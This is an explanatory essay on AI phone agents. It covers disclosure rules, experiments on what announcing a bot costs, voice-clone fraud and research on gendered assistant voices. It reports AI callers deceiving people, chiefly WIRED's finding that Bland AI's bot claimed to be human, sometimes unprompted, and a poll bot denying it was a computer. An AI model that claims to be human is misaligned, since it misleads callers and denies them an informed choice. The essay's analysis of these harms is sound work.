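A machine that passes as a person on the phone can do harm even if the call goes perfectly, because the person who answers can't choose whether to talk to a machine. As soon as Dave Strauss had that choice, he told the booking bot never to call again. His case doesn't show how many people would refuse, but the harm doesn't depend on that number, because people who would have agreed also had a right to be asked.

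A rule requiring machines to identify themselves on calls could prevent most of this harm, even if only honest companies followed it. The firms that make booking agents trade under their own names and have little to gain from breaking the law to book an appointment.

Businesses have more temptation to pass a bot off as human when it is selling something. In 2024 WIRED tested a phone bot from Bland AI, a start-up that sells automated calls to businesses, and reported that it claimed to be human when instructed to, and sometimes without instructions. Google's Duplex did not mention that it was a machine in its first demonstrations, but a receptionist who asked might still have learned the truth. Asking a bot that lies leaves the person worse off, because the answer removes a correct suspicion.

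A machine that passes as a person can also mislead customers about the product. A salesperson who says "I sleep on this mattress myself" gives the customer some evidence about the mattress. If a machine says it, the claim is false, even if every specification the machine gives is accurate.

There is less evidence about how much such lies increase sales. *Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which about 4,300 Americans discussed politics by phone with AI callers. They changed their views more on defence spending than on aid to the poor, so the topic can affect how much an AI caller persuades people. But the researchers compared different voices and did not compare callers who admitted to being machines with callers who hid it. A fair test of that difference would give both kinds of caller the same sales pitch.

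A disclosure rule can constrain a company like Bland AI, whose customers are ordinary businesses. It has to cover both the firm that supplies the bot and the firm that writes its script, since either can make the bot claim to be human. It also has to require a truthful answer whenever someone asks whether they are talking to a machine, because they may have missed the greeting.

### Fraud

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters began receiving a recorded call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in it. Barrington and colleagues report that the call reached an estimated tens of thousands of Democrats. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with ElevenLabs, which offered voice cloning from $5 a month.

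Kramer was fined $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, was fined $1 million. Prosecutors also charged Kramer with two dozen crimes, including voter suppression, but a jury acquitted him of all charges, according to a Courthouse News report cited by Croucher. The size of the campaign shows how cheaply one person can fake a message from a president, but not how many voters believed it or stayed at home.

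In 2025 an impostor imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to contact three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. Croucher points out that the impostor left voicemails. Both schemes therefore avoided live conversation, where machines have so far been easiest to detect. Croucher expects the next impostor to be able to reply in real time.

He also expects AI to help fraudsters deceive a wider range of people. In 2012 the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that fraudsters send absurd emails about Nigerian princes because only the most gullible people reply, so the fraudsters don't waste hours on anyone else. With a machine that can hold endless conversations, fraudsters spend almost no time on each one and can try everybody.

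It is hard to measure how much phone fraud already uses AI voices. Americans lost $665 million to phone fraud in early 2026, according to Görander's article *Businesses are embracing AI in calls, and so are scammers*, written for Sinch, which sells calling and messaging services to businesses. That figure doesn't separate AI voices from human ones. Totals based on victims' complaints could never separate them cleanly, because someone fooled by a synthetic voice may still not know it was synthetic.

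Phone fraud by AI can also work when the victim knows the caller is a machine. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, 124 of the 240 volunteers gave the caller a secret, such as a password. Afterwards, 197 of the 240 said they had soon noticed that the caller was AI. If they remembered correctly, at least 81 people gave away the secret despite noticing. An automated call that appears to come from the IT department can seem routine in an office. However, the secrets were made up, and people might guard their own more carefully.

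Warning volunteers about phone fraud protected the secret better than relying on them to judge the voice by ear. Of the 60 volunteers told only to act professionally, 46 gave away the secret, compared with 20 of the 60 who were told that fraudsters had already targeted the company by phone.

A duty to announce would not have stopped Kramer, whose plan depended on voters believing they were hearing the president. But ordinary companies supplied both the voice and the phone line. A law requiring cloning services to check that a speaker had agreed, and phone companies to check who was calling, could block some frauds even if the fraudster ignored every rule. It would do less against people who run the software on their own computers. Dessa isn't a cloning tool, but it already runs on a powerful laptop, where no company could check what it says.

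### Doubting real people

Fraudulent calls may harm even people who never receive one, because listeners become less willing to believe genuine callers. A hospital calling about a test result has to overcome the same suspicion as a fraudster. People with flat or unusual voices probably suffer most, since listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* tended to mistake restrained speakers for machines.

The best evidence for this is the fall in trust that Müller and Choong measured, but their players knew or soon worked out that about half the clips were fake. Someone who answers the phone at work has no such reason for doubt, and may also be too busy to think about it. The game shows that people now suspect more real voices when asked to judge them, but it doesn't show that they hang up on more real callers.

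People can't yet rely on software to detect machine voices for them. Müller and Choong's own detector was right 94.5% of the time on the clips in the game. But when Barrington and colleagues tried four audio detectors on their video calls, even the best was wrong about 23% of the time. At that error rate, a detector would catch about 15 of the 20 machines in the receptionist's 100 calls and wrongly flag about 18 of the 80 people. That is better than she did by ear, but the detector would still flag more people than machines.

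A rule requiring machines to identify themselves would help her more. Suppose 18 of the 20 machines belong to honest companies and follow it. Of the other 82 callers, 80 are people. If she assumes all 82 are people, she makes two mistakes. If she tries to pick out the last two machines by ear, she will probably catch one and wrongly suspect 26 people.

She would do better to check the request than to judge the voice. When a caller asks for a password or a payment, she can ring back on a number she already has. In the phone experiment, 48 of the 116 volunteers who didn't comply with the caller's request put the caller off in a similar way, for example by asking for an email. Croucher reports that the FBI advises families to agree on a secret word, which works however good the clone is. The experiments suggest that listening for tone and word choice, which the FBI also advises, will often lead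 people to doubt the wrong caller.

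## What does announcing the machine cost, and does it work?

Announcing that a caller is a machine can lose a company most of its sales or have little effect, depending on what the call is about. In a 2019 experiment with loan offers, a bot that announced itself at the start made about 80% fewer sales than one that didn't. In a 2025 experiment, an AI announced itself at the start of job interviews, and only about 5% of applicants refused to go on.

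### A loan offer by phone

In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a sales call from a person or a bot. Leeuwis reports in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?* that the customers had good credit and had paid 11 of the 12 instalments on a loan. The caller offered to renew the loan on special terms, valid for only 24 hours. The bot had a female voice, and 97% of customers didn't notice it was a machine.

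The researchers compared six kinds of caller. The table shows how well five of them sold relative to the sixth, a bot that never said it was a machine.

| Caller | Sales |
|---|---|
| The company's best workers (top fifth) | About the same |
| Its weakest workers (bottom fifth) | About a quarter as many |
| Bot that announced itself at the start | About 80% fewer |
| Bot that announced itself at the end of the conversation | Fewer than if it waited for the customer's decision |
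| Bot that announced itself after the customer had decided | Nearly as many |

If the unannounced bot and the company's best workers each sold to 20 of every 100 customers, the weakest workers would sell to about 5, and a bot that announced itself in one sentence at the start would sell to about 4.

Leeuwis reports that more than 56% of customers hung up after the announcement, but these hang-ups account for only part of the drop in purchases. In the example, up to 44 customers would stay on the line. If they bought as often as customers who heard no announcement, they would make about 9 purchases, not 4. Calls with an early announcement were also much shorter.

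Luo and colleagues conclude that customers who were told they were talking to a bot were curt with it and bought less because they thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. They call this perception subjective, since the same bot matched the best workers when customers didn't know what it was. Its performance is good evidence that it could deliver the sales pitch. But the calls followed a tight script, and a customer might reasonably doubt that a bot of that time could answer an unusual question about their loan.

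In Fox School's *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020), Luo says that sales can fall just as far if a customer realises on their own that "it's just a robot on the line". The experiment provides little evidence for this, because only about 3% of customers noticed.

The loss may be larger or smaller today. Customers who had more experience with AI reacted less strongly to the announcement, and many more people have used AI since 2019. Current bots can also answer questions that aren't in a script. But after years of automated sales calls, people may hang up faster than they did in 2019. The experiment is also weak evidence about agents that call to book a table, because a restaurant usually wants the booking, while few people want an unexpected loan offer.

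Leeuwis advises companies to reveal the bot only after the customer has decided, because disclosure then costs them little. That is because the customer can no longer use the information. A customer who learns after agreeing to a loan that the friendly woman was software has found out too late to ask for a person or to check what the software said. European law wouldn't allow a company to wait that long.

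### A game without voices

People also cooperate less with machines when no voice is involved. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. About half played with a person and half with a program. The researchers told some people in each group the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite.

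Participants cooperated 46% of the time with a program and 41% of the time with a human, because the program was better at sustaining cooperation. But people who knew their partner was a program cooperated about ten percentage points less than people who thought it was human, which eliminated the program's advantage. People also cooperated less with human partners they believed were programs, so the belief alone was enough to reduce cooperation.

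Part of the loss came from the program's design. It adjusted its strategy to its results, so when people betrayed it, it lowered its target and became less likely to try for mutual cooperation. A different program might have lost less when people were told it was a machine.

The researchers told another 190 participants that their partner was a bot, but that people tend to do better if they treat the bot like a human. The added advice made essentially no difference. It was only one sentence long, but the result suggests that companies can't win people over just by adding some reassurance to the greeting.

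Participants never heard their partner and could only cooperate or betray, so the experiment can't show how much a warm voice would have helped or whether people would have hung up.

### Truck drivers

Telling people that the caller was a bot had a much smaller negative effect in an experiment with 11,000 Chinese truck drivers. For *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan worked with a freight platform whose bot phoned drivers to ask whether they could carry a particular load. In some calls the bot introduced itself as AI. In others it used interjections such as "well" and fillers such as "um", and one version did all three.

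The table compares three versions with a plain bot that didn't announce itself. The figures are changes in percentage points, from the regressions in Xu and colleagues' online appendix.

| Version of the bot | Drivers who responded | Drivers who intended to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, without hesitations | −11.1 | +0.8 (no clear difference) |
| Unannounced, with interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
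| Announced, with interjections and fillers | +1.8 (no clear difference) | +15.0 |

The plain bot got about 11 fewer responses per 100 calls when it announced itself, but it apparently lost very few drivers who wanted the load. The announcement is unlikely to have lowered the share who intended to take the load by more than about 2.4 percentage points. Most of the drivers who hung up may not have wanted the load anyway. If so, the announcement saved them some time and did the platform little harm.

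Interjections and fillers made up for the responses lost to the announcement. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* reports that they helped about as much with the announcement as without it, which is true of drivers' intention to take the load but not of their responses. Among bots that used both, the announced one still got about 5.5 fewer responses per 100 calls than the unannounced one.

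This supports the view that a human-sounding voice is acceptable as long as it is announced as a machine, since the platform could be honest and still find more drivers willing than with its original bot. It also shows that a company can use a few well-placed "um"s to influence people even when they have been told they are talking to a machine.

### Job applicants and survey panels

In the largest of these experiments, the people who answered had a strong reason to stay on the line because they were applying for jobs. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 67,056 applications, about 60% to an AI interviewer, 20% to a human one, and 20% to a choice between the two.

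The AI, called Anna, followed the same interview guide as the human recruiters. It told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI and explained that a human recruiter would review the interview and decide whether to hire them.

Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a human, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. According to the 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms*, the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. The AI covered more of the guide's topics than human recruiters did, which may have given decision-makers more information.

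About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% failed for technical reasons. Applicants found the AI less natural than a human interviewer but were about equally willing to recommend the company to a friend.

When applicants could choose between the AI and a human recruiter, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. This probably overstates how much they liked talking to it, because the AI could interview them immediately, while a recruiter had to find a time. Jabarian and Henkel suggest that convenience may be a main reason for the choice.

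The experiment can't show what effect the announcement had, because the AI always announced itself. Some of the applicants who stayed may have been as reluctant as those who refused, but needed the job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) adds that the evidence comes from one recruitment company and mostly from entry-level service jobs. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study.

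Americans on a survey panel were much quicker to hang up. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025), an AI called 104 people who had agreed to take paid phone surveys. It told them at the start that it was an AI and let them end the call. Of the 70 who answered, 29 hung up during the introduction and 30 finished the survey.

In an earlier round of calls to the same panel, 58% of those who answered left before the first question, compared with 41% in the second round. Between the rounds, the developers fixed a stutter and shortened the AI's delays. Those changes may have kept more people on the line, but the second round also took place on weekdays instead of over a weekend, and the people who most disliked the first call may not have answered again. Some of the researchers had built the system themselves. Every call included the announcement, so how many people left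 because of it is again unknown.

Together, the experiments suggest that people tolerate an announced machine better when they want what the call offers and a human will make the final decision. The truck drivers could get work, and a person would discuss the price with them later. The job applicants knew a recruiter would judge them. The loan customers had not asked for a call and were asked to decide within a day. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also differed in country, year and technology.

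### Do people hear the announcement and use it?

Many people clearly hear the announcement, because they hang up. It is less clear how much of it the people who stay on the line take in. Aissist, which sells AI customer service, cites a 2026 survey by the communications company Twilio in which 81% of brands said their AI identifies itself immediately, but only 22% of consumers said it does. Consumers may miss or forget announcements, but companies may also exaggerate how often they make them. Researchers could test this better by asking people a day after a call whether they had spoken to a person or a machine, and comparing their answers with the recording.

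Some announcements are also easy to misunderstand. In Xu and colleagues' sample calls, the bot introduced itself with a Chinese phrase that literally means "intelligent customer service". In its next turn it called itself "the dispatcher", as the unannounced bot did. A driver who missed the introduction would have heard only a human job title. The experiment may therefore underestimate the negative effect of a clearer announcement.

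People who notice the announcement don't always hold it against the machine. In Jabarian and Henkel's survey, few applicants felt discriminated against because of their gender, but the share was lower among those interviewed by the AI (3.3%) than among those interviewed by a human (6.0%). Leybzon and colleagues cite older research in which people's answers to sensitive questions were less biased when no human interviewer was involved. Someone embarrassed about a debt or an illness might prefer to talk to software, and with an announcement they know they can speak more freely, provided that no person will listen to the recording.

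People still respond to a voice's human manner when they know it is artificial. Among truck drivers who heard the announcement, those who also heard interjections and fillers were about 13 percentage points more likely to respond and 14 points more likely to intend to take the load. UNC Kenan-Flagler reports that drivers also shared more information with the more human-sounding bot, which the researchers interpret as a sign of trust.

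In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans used a simulated language model that either answered only in text or also spoke its answers aloud. People who heard it speak thought it was more human and rated its information as more accurate, even though the information was no better.

In Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' medical experiment, a human-like voice made no measurable difference to how often people followed the AI's advice, so the effect has limits. A human manner may make people more willing to talk to a machine without making them much more willing to change their minds. But agreeing to carry a load is more than talking, and people selling loans would welcome an effect that size.

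### When and how to announce

These experiments thoroughly tested only announcements made at the start, which give people the information while they can still use it. Companies may be able to put off fewer customers by changing the wording. Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered an experiment, *Justification for AI Use*, on whether customers who ring a service line are less likely to hang up if the AI adds a sentence explaining why the company uses it.

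Disclosing only when someone asks is cheaper for the company, but it helps very few people. In the loan experiment, 97% of customers didn't notice they were talking to a machine, so only about 3 in 100 would have had a reason to ask. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a call to a Brisbane radio host from an AI property salesman named Daniel. The host, who interviews people for a living, took several minutes to realise that Daniel wasn't a person.

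A machine may also give a false answer when asked whether it is one. In the ACLU's *Telemarketing calls and blurring human computer divide*, a writer recalls answering a telephone poll and becoming suspicious of the woman asking the questions. When the writer asked if she was a computer, the voice replied, "No, of course not!" with exactly the same laugh it had given earlier. The writer had to ask a few more odd questions to be sure it was a computer.

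That poll used a much older system, but newer models don't always tell the truth either. In WIRED's test, Bland AI's phone bot sometimes claimed to be human without being instructed to, whereas the booking bot that called Dave Strauss said it was a machine as soon as he asked. The answer depends on the company's instructions as well as the underlying model, so the same model can answer truthfully in one company's product and falsely in another's.

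A fair test of models would therefore use the same sincere question under different instructions. The instructions might only give the model a human name, tell it to stay in character, or order it to deny being an AI. A model that lies when given only a human name has a fault that its developer should fix. If it lies only when ordered to, the company that wrote the instructions deserves most of the blame, though the developer could still train the model to refuse.

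Repeated reminders could help people who miss the greeting or pick up the phone halfway through. They make more sense in a twenty-minute interview than in a half-minute booking. If the people who most object to machines hang up at the first announcement, later reminders may not drive many more away, but that is a guess. A bot would lose nothing by not calling itself a dispatcher right after announcing that it is AI.

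A voice marked with a ring modulator would continuously remind listeners that they are talking to a machine, but it would probably lose more responses than an announcement alone. Even without a metallic effect, the plain announced bot got fewer responses from truck drivers than the announced bot with human-like hesitations. A company would have to measure how many more people hang up on a marked voice, and how many who missed the greeting still realise it is a machine.

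### Prejudice or consent?

People draw opposite conclusions from the lost loan sales. One side blames them on prejudice against bots. The bot was as good at its job as the best workers, so customers who refused it because they thought it ignorant or cold were wrong, and some may have missed a loan that suited them. On this view, a duty to announce the bot protects a bias and harms both the company and its customers.

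The other side argues that the lost sales show how much customers' consent depended on a false belief. If 20 of 100 people agree to a loan when they think the caller is a woman in a call centre, and only 4 agree when they know it is software, then 16 sales depended on their not knowing. Similarly, a used-car dealer whose sales fall by 80% when he mentions that the cars have been in accidents can't complain that buyers are prejudiced, even if the repairs were excellent.

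The comparison with cars isn't perfect, because an accident can affect how a car drives, while a loan has the same terms whoever offers it. But customers may also stay on the line because hanging up on a person feels rude, and that reason disappears when they learn they are talking to software. They are right that software won't be hurt, so hanging up for this reason isn't a prejudice about what the bot can do.

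Research on debt collection suggests that such feelings matter. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that AI callers were substantially less effective than humans at getting people to repay late loans, perhaps partly because promises made to an AI felt less binding. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid slightly less than those who had dealt only with humans. The study compared AI callers with human ones, so it did not measure the effect of announcing the machine. Still, if a promise to a person feels more binding, a machine that passes as a person benefits from a sense of obligation that it isn't owed.

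Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues consider whether people might accept hidden machines in exchange for better results. In their game, people who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so they could benefit from wrongly believing that a machine was human. They point out that a machine can't ask someone for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a machine. People would have to agree in advance to a general policy of letting machines deceive them in some situations.

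They compare this to orchestra auditions held behind a screen so that the jury can't see whether a musician is a man or a woman. But the jury knows about the screen and can choose to use it, whereas the loan customers didn't know anything was hidden, and the company that hid it made the money. In Nature Middle East (2019), a commentator named Mittelstadt preferred a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. An offer of credit with a 24-hour deadline could surely cause such harm.

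Even if all 16 lost customers were prejudiced, the company wouldn't be entitled to their business. People may turn down a loan for a bad reason or no reason. The prejudice argument does give companies a reason to show customers what their bots can do, and researchers a reason to find out how many refusals are based on a mistake.

To do that, they could tell the 20 customers who bought from the unannounced bot what it was, and ask them the next day to confirm the loan. If most confirmed, talking to a machine mattered little to them once they had heard the offer. If most withdrew, their consent had depended on believing they were talking to a person. When Luo and colleagues' bot announced itself after customers had decided, it kept nearly all its sales, which slightly favours the first possibility. But people tend to stick to a decision they have just made, especially if changing it means an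 awkward conversation, so a fair test would have to make withdrawing as easy as confirming.

Researchers could also follow the loans for a year. If customers who borrowed through the unannounced bot repaid as reliably as customers of the best human workers, and regretted the loan as rarely, then announcements probably lead some people to refuse a good offer. If they regretted it more often, an announcement would have protected them.

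In a third test, human workers would open some calls with "This is a sales call". If customers hung up on them almost as often as on the announced bot, much of the loss would come from recognising a sales call early rather than from feelings about machines. Researchers could then tell another group of customers how well the bot had performed on earlier calls. If sales recovered, customers had probably underestimated the bot. If they didn't, customers wanted a person for some other reason.

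## Do gendered voices change how people behave?

Critics of female assistants claim that listeners apply gender stereotypes to machine voices, and experiments moderately support this. They also claim that users treat an assistant worse if it sounds female, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their most important claim, that giving orders to such assistants changes how people treat women, appears to be untested. Some critics propose gender-ambiguous voices as a remedy, but these avoid only some of the stereotypes.

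### The first experiment

Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested whether a voice alone is enough to make people stereotype a computer by gender. They removed every other hint of gender from the computers and tested 40 people. One computer taught participants about "computers and technology" and "love and relationships". A second computer, with a different voice, then praised the first one's teaching.

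The researchers tested three gender stereotypes and found that participants applied all three to computers. For example, participants found praise more convincing when it came in a male voice. They also thought a female-voiced tutor was more informative about love and relationships than a male-voiced one, and less informative about technology. Afterwards, all the participants said that the voice's gender made no difference and that it would be ludicrous to stereotype a computer.

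Nobody had misled the participants about where the voices came from, so it seems people can stereotype a voice even when they know it belongs to a machine. Their denials also show that asking people whether a voice influences them is a poor way to find out.

However, 40 people is a small sample, and the voices were recordings of humans. Later research used clearly synthetic voices, pitched at 115 Hz for the "man" and 220 Hz for the "woman". When choosing between two options, people took the male-sounding computer's advice more often, so the use of human recordings doesn't fully explain the first result.

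### Later experiments

*Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (Jones and Zellou, 2024) updated the experiment and did not reproduce its best-known finding. A "TutorBot" taught 85 students in California ten facts on each of the two original topics. Each student heard one of Amazon's female voices on one topic and a male voice on the other. The students then took a memory test and rated the tutor from 0 to 100 for competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likeability.

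The voice's gender had no clear effect on any of these, but students found tutors with a Spanish accent less competent, knowledgeable and helpful than tutors with an American one. Students remembered the facts about equally well with both accents.

The margin of error was about the same for the accent as for the gender stereotype, so the experiment would probably have detected a stereotype as strong as the prejudice against the accent, but it could easily have missed one that was half as strong. Female voices got slightly higher helpfulness ratings on love and relationships, which fits the 1997 pattern but could be chance. The students could read every fact on the screen, which may have made the voice matter less.

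Jones and Zellou suggest that attitudes to gender may have changed since 1997. But they cite a 2020 study by Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg in which people rated a male-voiced assistant more competent and a female-voiced one more likeable, so changing attitudes can't be the whole explanation.

Another experiment found only half of that stereotype. In *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022) had 343 German speakers listen to an invented assistant called Kim. They made male, female and ambiguous versions of Kim from a single synthetic voice, so the versions differed in little except pitch and resonance. On scales from 1 to 5, listeners rated the female version higher than the male version for warmth and similar qualities (2.47 and 2.05), but found the two about equally capable (3.25 and 3.21). They also rated both higher for capability than for warmth, perhaps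 because people think of an assistant mainly as a tool.

*Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (Mahmood and Huang, 2023) reports an experiment in which forty people shopped with the help of a smart speaker. They rated its female voice as slightly more competent than its male one (4.00 against 3.83 out of 5), the reverse of the stereotype that men are more competent. They also found the female voice more human-like. The two voices came from different websites, so participants may have been responding to quality rather than gender.

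Comparing one female voice with one male voice often causes this problem. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) found that listeners could tell an introverted assistant from an extroverted one when the voices were female but not when they were male. But the introverted male voice had a noticeable Southern US accent, which may have confused listeners, so the result doesn't establish that people read more personality into women's voices. To draw conclusions about gender, researchers need several voices of each gender or, like Mooshammer and Etzrodt, versions of the same voice.

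Results for trust are weaker than those for personality. *Female by Default?* (Tolmeijer, Wahdatehagh and Bernstein, 2021) reports the flight-booking experiment that Naim Zirau worked on. Its 234 participants attributed stereotypical traits to the voices but didn't trust the gendered voices significantly more or less than an ambiguous one. The review *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* calls the findings on pitch inconclusive for assistants in service roles, though it found only three such studies.

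Gender also made little difference when people judged how well robots would do various jobs. Georgia Tech researchers expected to find sexism, but the university's *People Think Robots Are Pretty Incompetent and Not Funny, New Study Says* reports no significant bias, apart from a slight preference, possibly due to chance, for a male robot to deliver packages. Participants thought robots of either gender would be bad at many jobs, which may be why gender mattered so little.

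On this evidence, the idea that female voices sound warmer has held up somewhat better than the idea that male voices sound more competent. Both effects are usually small, and an experiment with 40 or even 85 people can easily miss a small effect or exaggerate it.

### Do users prefer female voices?

People's preferences for male or female voices seem to depend on what the assistant is doing, although companies say that customers like and trust female voices. Mahmood and Huang review earlier studies in which people favoured a male voice for information and a female one for social conversation. In another study, people trusted a female voice more to run a home and a male voice more to run an office. A study of Siri found no gender bias for factual or humorous questions, although people tended to trust voices of their own gender.

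Any preference may be too small to affect how well the assistant serves people. In Mahmood and Huang's own experiment, participants rated the female voice less than a fifth of a point higher for competence. The voice's gender made no clear difference to their satisfaction with how the assistant handled its mistakes.

A popular explanation for the preference for women's voices is that people get used to their mother's voice as babies. *Do Men Have No Need for “Feminist” Artificial Intelligence?* mentions this as a possible reason why people often prefer women's natural speech, but adds that findings for synthetic speech are inconsistent. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI assistants female by default* quotes Caspar Addyman, who studies babies, as saying he knows of no evidence that the preference lasts beyond about eight months of age. A preference formed in infancy also wouldn't explain why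 adults want a man's voice for some tasks.

These experiments don't show how preferences differ between countries, because the voices and tasks varied along with the nationalities. Zirau told National Geographic that a listener's age, gender and understanding of the assistant's task all seem to affect how they react to a voice. To find out which voice its customers prefer, a bank would have to test several voices on them, with questions about their accounts.

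### Do people treat female-sounding machines worse?

People may insult female machines more often than male ones. *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (2022) describes a 2012 study in which users verbally abused a female-looking agent most, an androgynous-looking one less and a male-looking one least. Critics would expect this result, but the study compared the agents' appearance rather than their voices, and users may react differently to a woman's voice than to a picture of a woman. Robin Labs' figure for sexually explicit conversations doesn't help here because it doesn't compare female assistants with male ones.

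Mahmood and Huang observed people ordering items from a speaker that a researcher secretly controlled from behind a partition. The speaker made deliberate mistakes, such as confusing "flour" with "flower", and then either apologised or offered a $10 credit. Men talked over it during 19.8% of these mistakes and women during 9.6%. Whether the voice sounded male, female or ambiguous made no clear difference.

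That is only weak evidence against the idea that men interrupt assistants because they sound like women. The 231 trials the researchers analysed included only about 33 interruptions, or around 11 for each kind of voice, so they could have detected only a large difference between the voices.

The men did smile, nod, or make other faces and gestures about twice as often with the female voice as with the male voice, especially when it apologised. Mahmood and Huang interpret this as more social behaviour, though some of the gestures expressed confusion. The men may have liked an apologetic woman's voice, which would worry critics such as Noble, but this isn't mistreatment.

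The largest of these experiments on behaviour used labels instead of voices. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people play the prisoner's dilemma, the game that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used. A label described each partner as a human or an AI and as male, female, non-binary or without a gender. Participants also predicted what their partner would do, so the researchers could distinguish people who betrayed a partner they expected to cooperate, which the researchers call exploitation, from people who betrayed a partner they expected to betray them.

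The table converts their results into the number of choices out of 100. It combines human and AI partners.

| What participants did | Female partner | Male partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 59 | 40 |
| Betrayed a partner they expected to cooperate | 20 | 11 |
| Betrayed a partner they expected to betray them | 21 | 49 |

Participants exploited female partners almost twice as often as male ones, but they also cooperated with them much more. Both differences have a lot to do with trust. Participants expected about 73 of 100 female partners to cooperate, but only about 40 of 100 male ones. Among the partners they expected to cooperate, they exploited about 28% of both the female and the male ones. So they seem to have exploited female partners more often because they trusted more of them, not because they were more willing to exploit a trusted partner who was female.

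Bazazi and colleagues found a similar general pattern for human and AI partners, but participants exploited AI with a female label most often. They also cooperated significantly less with female AI than with women. Men exploited AI partners more than human ones, while women cooperated about equally with both.

This is probably the best evidence that calling a machine female can make people more likely to exploit it. It also fits the critics' concern that people expect women, and therefore female machines, to be accommodating. But a word and an icon on a screen may have drawn more attention to gender than a voice would. Players in a prisoner's dilemma also don't give orders, so the game can't show whether people are ruder to Alexa than they would be to an assistant with a male name.

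### Do users then treat women differently?

All these experiments measure how ideas about men and women affect people's reactions to machines. The UNESCO report's main claim is that using a female assistant in turn changes how people treat women. None of the experiments measured how participants treated women afterwards. Bazazi and colleagues mention that such effects might extend to human relationships, but they didn't test this. The claim appears to be untested in both adults and children.

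Besides teaching users to expect obedience from women, Alexa's replies might teach girls who hear them to be equally obliging. According to a statement that accompanied the UNESCO report, quoted by National Geographic, assistants' "hardwired subservience" also "models how women respond to requests". This is plausible because children do seem to copy some of what they see robots do, but that doesn't show that they copy a voice's gender role.

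A convincing test would have to last months, because the argument depends on repetition. Researchers could give families the same speaker, with a female or male voice chosen at random. A year later, they could observe how the children speak to unfamiliar male and female teachers. They would need teachers of both sexes to tell whether a child had learned a gender stereotype or had become ruder to everyone.

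Google made a similar study possible when it assigned its assistant's voices at random. Researchers with access to its records could compare people first given a female voice with people first given a male one. They would have to keep everyone in their original group, even those who later changed the voice, because people who switch may already have different attitudes to women. The records would show only how people talked to the assistant, so the researchers would also need to find out how those people treated women.

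Such a study would probably need thousands of people, since any effect of the speaker is likely to be small and parents, teachers and television also influence how people treat women. If the study found no effect, the UNESCO report's main causal argument would be much weaker. Someone could still object that selling an obedient assistant with a woman's voice is demeaning, because that objection doesn't depend on whether the assistant changes how customers treat women.

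### Do gender-ambiguous voices help?

Most listeners hear a gender in voices designed to be ambiguous, but they disagree about which one. In the experiment with Kim, the ambiguous version averaged 2.82 on a scale from 1 (male) to 5 (female), close to the midpoint. But only 20% of listeners chose the midpoint, while 46% heard the voice as at least somewhat male and 34% as at least somewhat female. They were less certain about this version than about the clearly male and clearly female ones, for which about nine in ten chose the extreme end of the scale.

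*Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices* (2024) recommends that designers capture such disagreement by measuring how much listeners vary in the gender they choose, not just how certain they feel. It also warns that very deep male voices are hard to make ambiguous, because raising their pitch enough lowers the quality.

What a voice talks about may influence the gender people hear. Kim, the ambiguous voice, spoke about aeroplanes, penguins or love, and the assigned topic made no clear difference. But listeners who thought of their topic as feminine heard Kim as about two points more female than those who thought of theirs as masculine. Mooshammer and Etzrodt conclude that people use the topic as a clue to the voice's gender. People could also use the voice's gender as a clue to the topic, so that someone who hears a woman talking about penguins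 may decide that penguins are a feminine topic.

*New study! How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender* (2025) reports that listeners tended to hear Quinn, Siri's gender-neutral voice, as female, especially while seeing a woman's portrait. A company that gives an ambiguous voice a feminine name or face may therefore make it much less ambiguous. Sometimes people's expectations are enough to have this effect. UXmatters' *The Sound of Silence* (2018) describes a designer whose client kept talking about a voice as if it were a woman's, although the designer had meant it to be genderless.

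Listeners may apply stereotypes even to a voice whose gender they can't identify. They rated Kim's ambiguous version between the other two for warmth, but as less capable than the female version. Mahmood and Huang report that the ambiguous voice in the experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues attracted implicit biases similar to those for a female voice. In the prisoner's dilemma, participants treated partners labelled non-binary or without a gender much like female ones, but treated male partners differently. Removing the female label may therefore do little to prevent exploitation.

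Mahmood and Huang are more optimistic and think an ambiguous voice could reduce bias, but their participants found it more robotic than either gendered voice and less warm than the female one. The voice, made by raising a male voice by two semitones (about 12%), also wasn't very ambiguous. On a scale from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine), it averaged 3.25 in a pilot with 16 people but 3.93 in the main experiment, about halfway between neutral and the original male voice. Their results may partly reflect how people react to a slightly distorted man's voice.

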